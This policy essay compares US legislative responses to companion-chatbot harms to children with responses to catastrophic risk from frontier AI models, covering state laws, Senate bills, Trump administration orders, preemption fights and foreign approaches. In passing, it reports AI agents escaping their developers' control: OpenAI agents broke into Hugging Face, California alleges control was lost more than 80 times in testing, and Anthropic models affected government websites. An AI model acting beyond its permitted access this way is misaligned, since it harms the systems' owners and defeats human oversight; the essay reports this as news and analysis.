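On 16 September 2025, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee how their sons had died. Less than eight months later, a Senate committee voted unanimously to ban companion chatbots for children. Amodei, Altman and Musk got less far when they asked the government, a year after the parents testified, to oversee their own industry more closely. Almost three months later, Congress had passed nothing in response.

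But the chatbot ban had not become law either, and the harshest federal action against an AI company in 2026 concerned powerful models rather than child safety. Child safety moved legislators further than catastrophic risk did, most clearly in the states, but the same was not true of the White House.

### Child safety since the Senate hearing

Officials were already worried about chatbots when the parents testified. In August 2025, 45 attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, wrote to 12 AI companies about reports of sexual exchanges between chatbots and children. They warned that states were watching (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they test for and monitor harm (The Western Journal, *Congress Moves to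 Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*). The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, so it was not accusing anyone of breaking the law.

On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

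On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or causing certain other harms. He feared the bill would amount to a complete ban for minors.

Two weeks later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would impose such a ban nationwide. Character.AI announced the next day that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and did so by late November. The company was also facing lawsuits and questions from the FTC, so the bill was not the only pressure on it.

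States went further in 2026, while Congress hesitated, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reported in June. In September California required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. New York's law, which Hochul signed on 28 October, is harsher. According to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), it prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to a minor, including flattery, encouragement of secrecy and claims to be a real person. From January 2027 the attorney general can sue developers that break the law, and penalties include shutting the chatbot down and destroying data. A shutdown is a much heavier penalty than the fines in the amended RAISE Act.

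New York may have trouble enforcing its ban. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that several of the categories are broad or undefined, and it isn't obvious how to tell friendliness from flattery.

Technology companies have tried to soften these laws too. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that they wanted wording that would exempt some of their key products. So industry lobbying can't by itself explain why child safety moved lawmakers further, unless the companies lobbied less hard on it.

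The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, as Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports. The bill would fine companies $250,000 per offence if their chatbots engaged minors in sexually explicit conversations or pushed them towards self-harm. It would also require companies to verify users' ages, though the committee limited this to companion chatbots before the vote. The committee also dropped a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human.

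Lawmakers then introduced more bills. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) compares the GUARD Act with the CHATBOT Act, which relies on parental controls and consent instead of a ban. In June, Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced another chatbot bill with the Democrat Adam Schiff, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In August, a Senate committee approved four child-safety proposals that conflicted with a package the House had already passed. Several senators called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

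By mid-November, supporters of online safety were trying to get one measure through Congress as part of the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the measure would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. A separate bill on sexual deepfakes had passed the Senate in January, but the House had still not taken it up. Almost everyone in Congress favours protecting children, but that hasn't been enough to pass a law on chatbots.

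### Catastrophic risk in Washington

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking frontier developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before its release. Sanger and Volz note that open models, including those from Chinese companies, are exempt. Trump signed the order in private and without notice, which Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes as a sign that his administration was divided.

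On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. According to the capture claim, frontier developers want licensing, yet Anthropic was the first company to suffer from this improvised version. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, so national security concerns probably influenced the order more than safety advocates did.

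In August the administration agreed a further voluntary framework with leading AI companies at the White House and kept it private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. They had reason to be, since a company seeking rules that benefit it would much prefer to negotiate them in a closed meeting. But until the text is published, outsiders can't tell whether it favours the companies that agreed to it.

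Trump's language changed more than his policy did. On 14 September he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The idea that regulation would bankrupt these companies contradicts Sacks, who thinks the rules would protect the leading ones from competition.

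On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and then announced an accord with the leading AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors.

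In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

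Congress was more active for about a week. Solender lists several bills that gained support from both parties after Coxon's resignation. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran promoted a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch". Senator John Kennedy planned a similar measure, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). But Republican Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House wouldn't act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing other things that Congress had failed to do (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)).

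Some members of Congress want far more than a kill switch. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar sponsor a bill against superintelligence, and *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that in late November Sanders called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, asked for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, close to what Amodei had proposed.

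| | Child safety | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | A unanimous Senate committee vote and a House package, but no chatbot law | Bills and letters, but no general law |
| White House and federal agencies | A study of seven companies | An order that kept two models off the market for 19 days, voluntary reviews and a voluntary accord |
| States | Audits, private lawsuits and bans on particular chatbot behaviour | Disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits |

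### Ninety-nine votes to one

Federal preemption could override much of what the states have done. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. They argued, among other things, that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, according to TechTarget's *State AI law moratorium shapes congressional debate*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

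Child safety played a large part in that defeat. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate. The compromise shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, unless those laws put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics feared that companies would use this condition to challenge almost any law. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise, saying it could let big technology companies keep exploiting children, and sponsored the amendment that removed the ban.

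The vote made opposition to the ban look stronger than it was, because Cruz and its other supporters joined the majority once they knew they had lost. Some senators also cared more about musicians or states' powers than about children. No state yet had a law in force on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so senators had little state regulation of it to defend.

Republicans tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The plan to put preemption in the defence bill also failed, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) note in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*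 that Sacks said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the administration's later attempts to override state laws, including a proposed FTC statement in July 2026 that laws like Colorado's conflict with federal regulation. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department. A threat of preemption may work even if it is legally doubtful, though Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons to weaken the law.

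The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). As introduced, the bill would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Those are close to the duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The bill would leave state protections for minors in place.

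The people who wanted to override state AI laws repeatedly made an exception for child safety but not for catastrophic risk. This is better evidence of child safety's political strength than any committee vote, because it shows what opponents of regulation thought they couldn't win. The exception is also good tactics, because it might persuade conservative family groups to stop fighting the rest of the override. These groups have defended state AI laws, and one of their researchers told NPR that Republican states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had led the way in holding companies accountable (KUCB's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026)).

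Trahan has since changed position. In November she proposed making the federal rules a floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Victims with names, and smaller requests

Several parents whose children had died or harmed themselves attended the committee vote on the GUARD Act, so any senator who opposed the bill had to do so in front of them. Advocates concerned with catastrophic risk can't bring victims to a hearing, because the catastrophes they warn about haven't happened.

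Psychologists call the general idea the identifiable victim effect. In a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave about twice as much money to help one named, hungry girl as to help millions described by statistics. But Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with a much larger sample and found no such difference, so the effect is less certain than its reputation suggests, at least for small donations.

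Sympathy for victims also hasn't been enough to get bills through Congress. Parents had campaigned for years for the Kids Online Safety Act, which covers social media. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but it died in the House. Sympathy seems to explain the hearings and the unanimous committee vote better than which bills become law.

Child safety bills are also narrower than bills on catastrophic risk. The GUARD Act's main ban covers one kind of product, which most AI companies could stop offering to minors without much loss. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-generated, when someone depicted in them asks. A Republican supporter of preemption praised it as a narrow law against a specific harm. A law on frontier models affects the military, the economy and competition with China, and Sanger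 and Volz point out that no single committee in Congress is responsible for all three.

Newsom's decisions support this explanation. He signed the milder bill and vetoed the stricter one on both child safety (SB 243 over AB 1064) and catastrophic risk (SB 53 over SB 1047). If only the subject mattered, he should have signed AB 1064 too. Some of child safety's apparent advantage comes from comparing a limited request with a much larger one.

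### How long lawmakers take after an incident

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." On that view, lawmakers had no such moment for catastrophic risk until recently, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Lawmakers' responses to the two subjects look more equal when measured from the first widely known incident. Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. Five months later, the federal government had taken no major action on companion chatbots. The Senate hearing came 11 months after the suit, and the committee vote 18 months after it. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026. By early December, less than five months later, Hawley had opened an investigation, members of both parties had revived several bills, and California had sued.

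Safety advocates had been warning Congress since 2023, and the break-in by itself changed little. Sanger and Volz report that many lawmakers thought of AI mainly as a dispute about data centres until the week Coxon resigned, seven weeks after the break-in. It may have taken both the break-in and an insider's resignation to get their attention.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Existing law let the parents sue before any legislature acted, and their suits produced evidence, publicity and witnesses. No one can bring such a suit over a catastrophe that has not happened, or after one that causes human extinction.

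This explanation seemed stronger before 16 November 2026, when Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His complaint relies on two ordinary California laws, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which he says include misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other people's systems. The second, public nuisance, covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta is applying it to a company whose software escaped, as a state might apply it to a factory that pollutes a river.

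California's attorney general alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the company's own reports and isn't a count of confirmed attacks. He didn't argue that AI might end the world. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he dismissed "science fiction fantasies" and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI".

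The state wants a penalty of 2,500 dollars from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be 400,000 dollars, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it also counted a million misled customers, each defendant would owe about 2.5 billion dollars. Bonta's other requests could matter more. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

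OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it is also a reason to pass a law that covers all of them. No court has ruled on the case.

The suit shows that a state can apply ordinary law to autonomous agents without passing a new statute or settling whether AI could cause extinction. But the suit became possible only after the agents had broken into a real company. Liability also deters less as the possible disaster grows, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the proposed liability shield in Illinois, has suggested that courts award extra damages after small accidents that could easily have been enormous, and the Hugging Face break-in is the sort of case he had in mind.

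### China, Trump and the new Congress

Johnson said in September that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. That objection doesn't apply to a rule against chatbots flirting with 13-year-olds, so rivalry with China helps explain why child safety met less resistance. The rivalry makes Washington reluctant to slow American companies down, but it can also favour regulation that controls who gets the technology. Export controls took Anthropic's models off the market, and in November leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip sales to China to the defence bill.

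Republican control partly explains federal inaction, mostly because of Trump. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials were afraid of getting ahead of the president. He also said technology executives had phoned Trump to complain about possible new policies, which the government then changed or dropped. This is one former official's account, without named companies or policies, but it describes corrosive capture more directly than most of the evidence from Congress.

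Party affiliation can't fully explain how officials have acted on AI. Most of the nine states that sued OpenAI over harm to users have Republican attorneys general, and Newsom and Hochul, both Democrats, weakened or vetoed safety bills. In June, according to Semafor, many Democrats in Congress preferred to wait until after the election to write a law because they expected to have more power then.

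Democrats have now won control of both chambers, and from January they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. A law on frontier models will therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature, so the new Congress won't clearly show whether party control was the obstacle.

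### Irritation with the executives

Lawmakers don't like the AI executives who are warning them. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, written for Axios in October, Curi (2026) reported that members of Congress and White House advisers saw these executives as a political liability because they promise prosperity and predict doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Curtis said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Amodei of "panic-inducing commentary".

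Anthropic had made things worse when Amodei attended the White House meeting on 29 September without mentioning incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about them on 8 October, and one official accused it of "hiding the ball". The company says it briefed the government as soon as its reviews were complete.

Anthropic then proposed a safety bill that included federal preemption and defined a catastrophe as an incident that kills at least 50 people. SB 53 uses a similar threshold, so lawyers would have found it unremarkable, but it sounds callous next to a mother's loss of one child. The preemption clause is awkward for Anthropic's defenders because many AI companies also want preemption. A senior Anthropic official later retreated from parts of the bill, and the company says it supports preemption only alongside rigorous federal rules.

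Lawmakers' distrust of AI executives probably made the executives' warnings about catastrophic risk somewhat less persuasive. Curtis had sponsored a chatbot bill four months before he complained about the executives, so he wasn't opposed to regulating their products. But Congress had done little about catastrophic risk long before this quarrel, when the warnings came from professors such as Bengio and Russell. Distrust also pushes some lawmakers towards regulation. Ro Khanna, for example, told Curi that people can't trust billionaires to make decisions that keep them safe.

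The irritation also weakens the capture claim that executives were using fear to win protective federal rules. By October they had annoyed both parties and drawn an FTC investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. They may have had such a plan and carried it out badly.

### Brussels, London and Beijing

The European Union has gone further on catastrophic risk than the US Congress has. The AI Act already binds developers of the most capable models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. On children, the Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it has no specific rules for companion chatbots. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for using them without parental consent. European legislators presumably feel as much sympathy for bereaved parents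 as American ones do, so sympathy alone can't determine which subject legislators act on first.

Britain looks more like the United States. It hosted the 2023 safety summit and has a respected government institute that tests frontier models, but the tests depend on the companies' cooperation. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill a year and a half later. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already requires many online services to protect children, and in February 2026 ministers said they would extend the law's rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

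China has also acted on companion chatbots. Draft rules from December 2025 would require a human to take over when a user talks of suicide, and a guardian's consent before a minor uses a chatbot for emotional companionship. Chinese officials have also begun to talk about catastrophic risk. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation, and an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Two months earlier, in his "hoax" post, Trump had written that Xi Jinping would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. An essay isn't a law, and China may not slow down either, but an American politician who rejects safety rules because China will never have any is relying on a prediction that now looks less certain.
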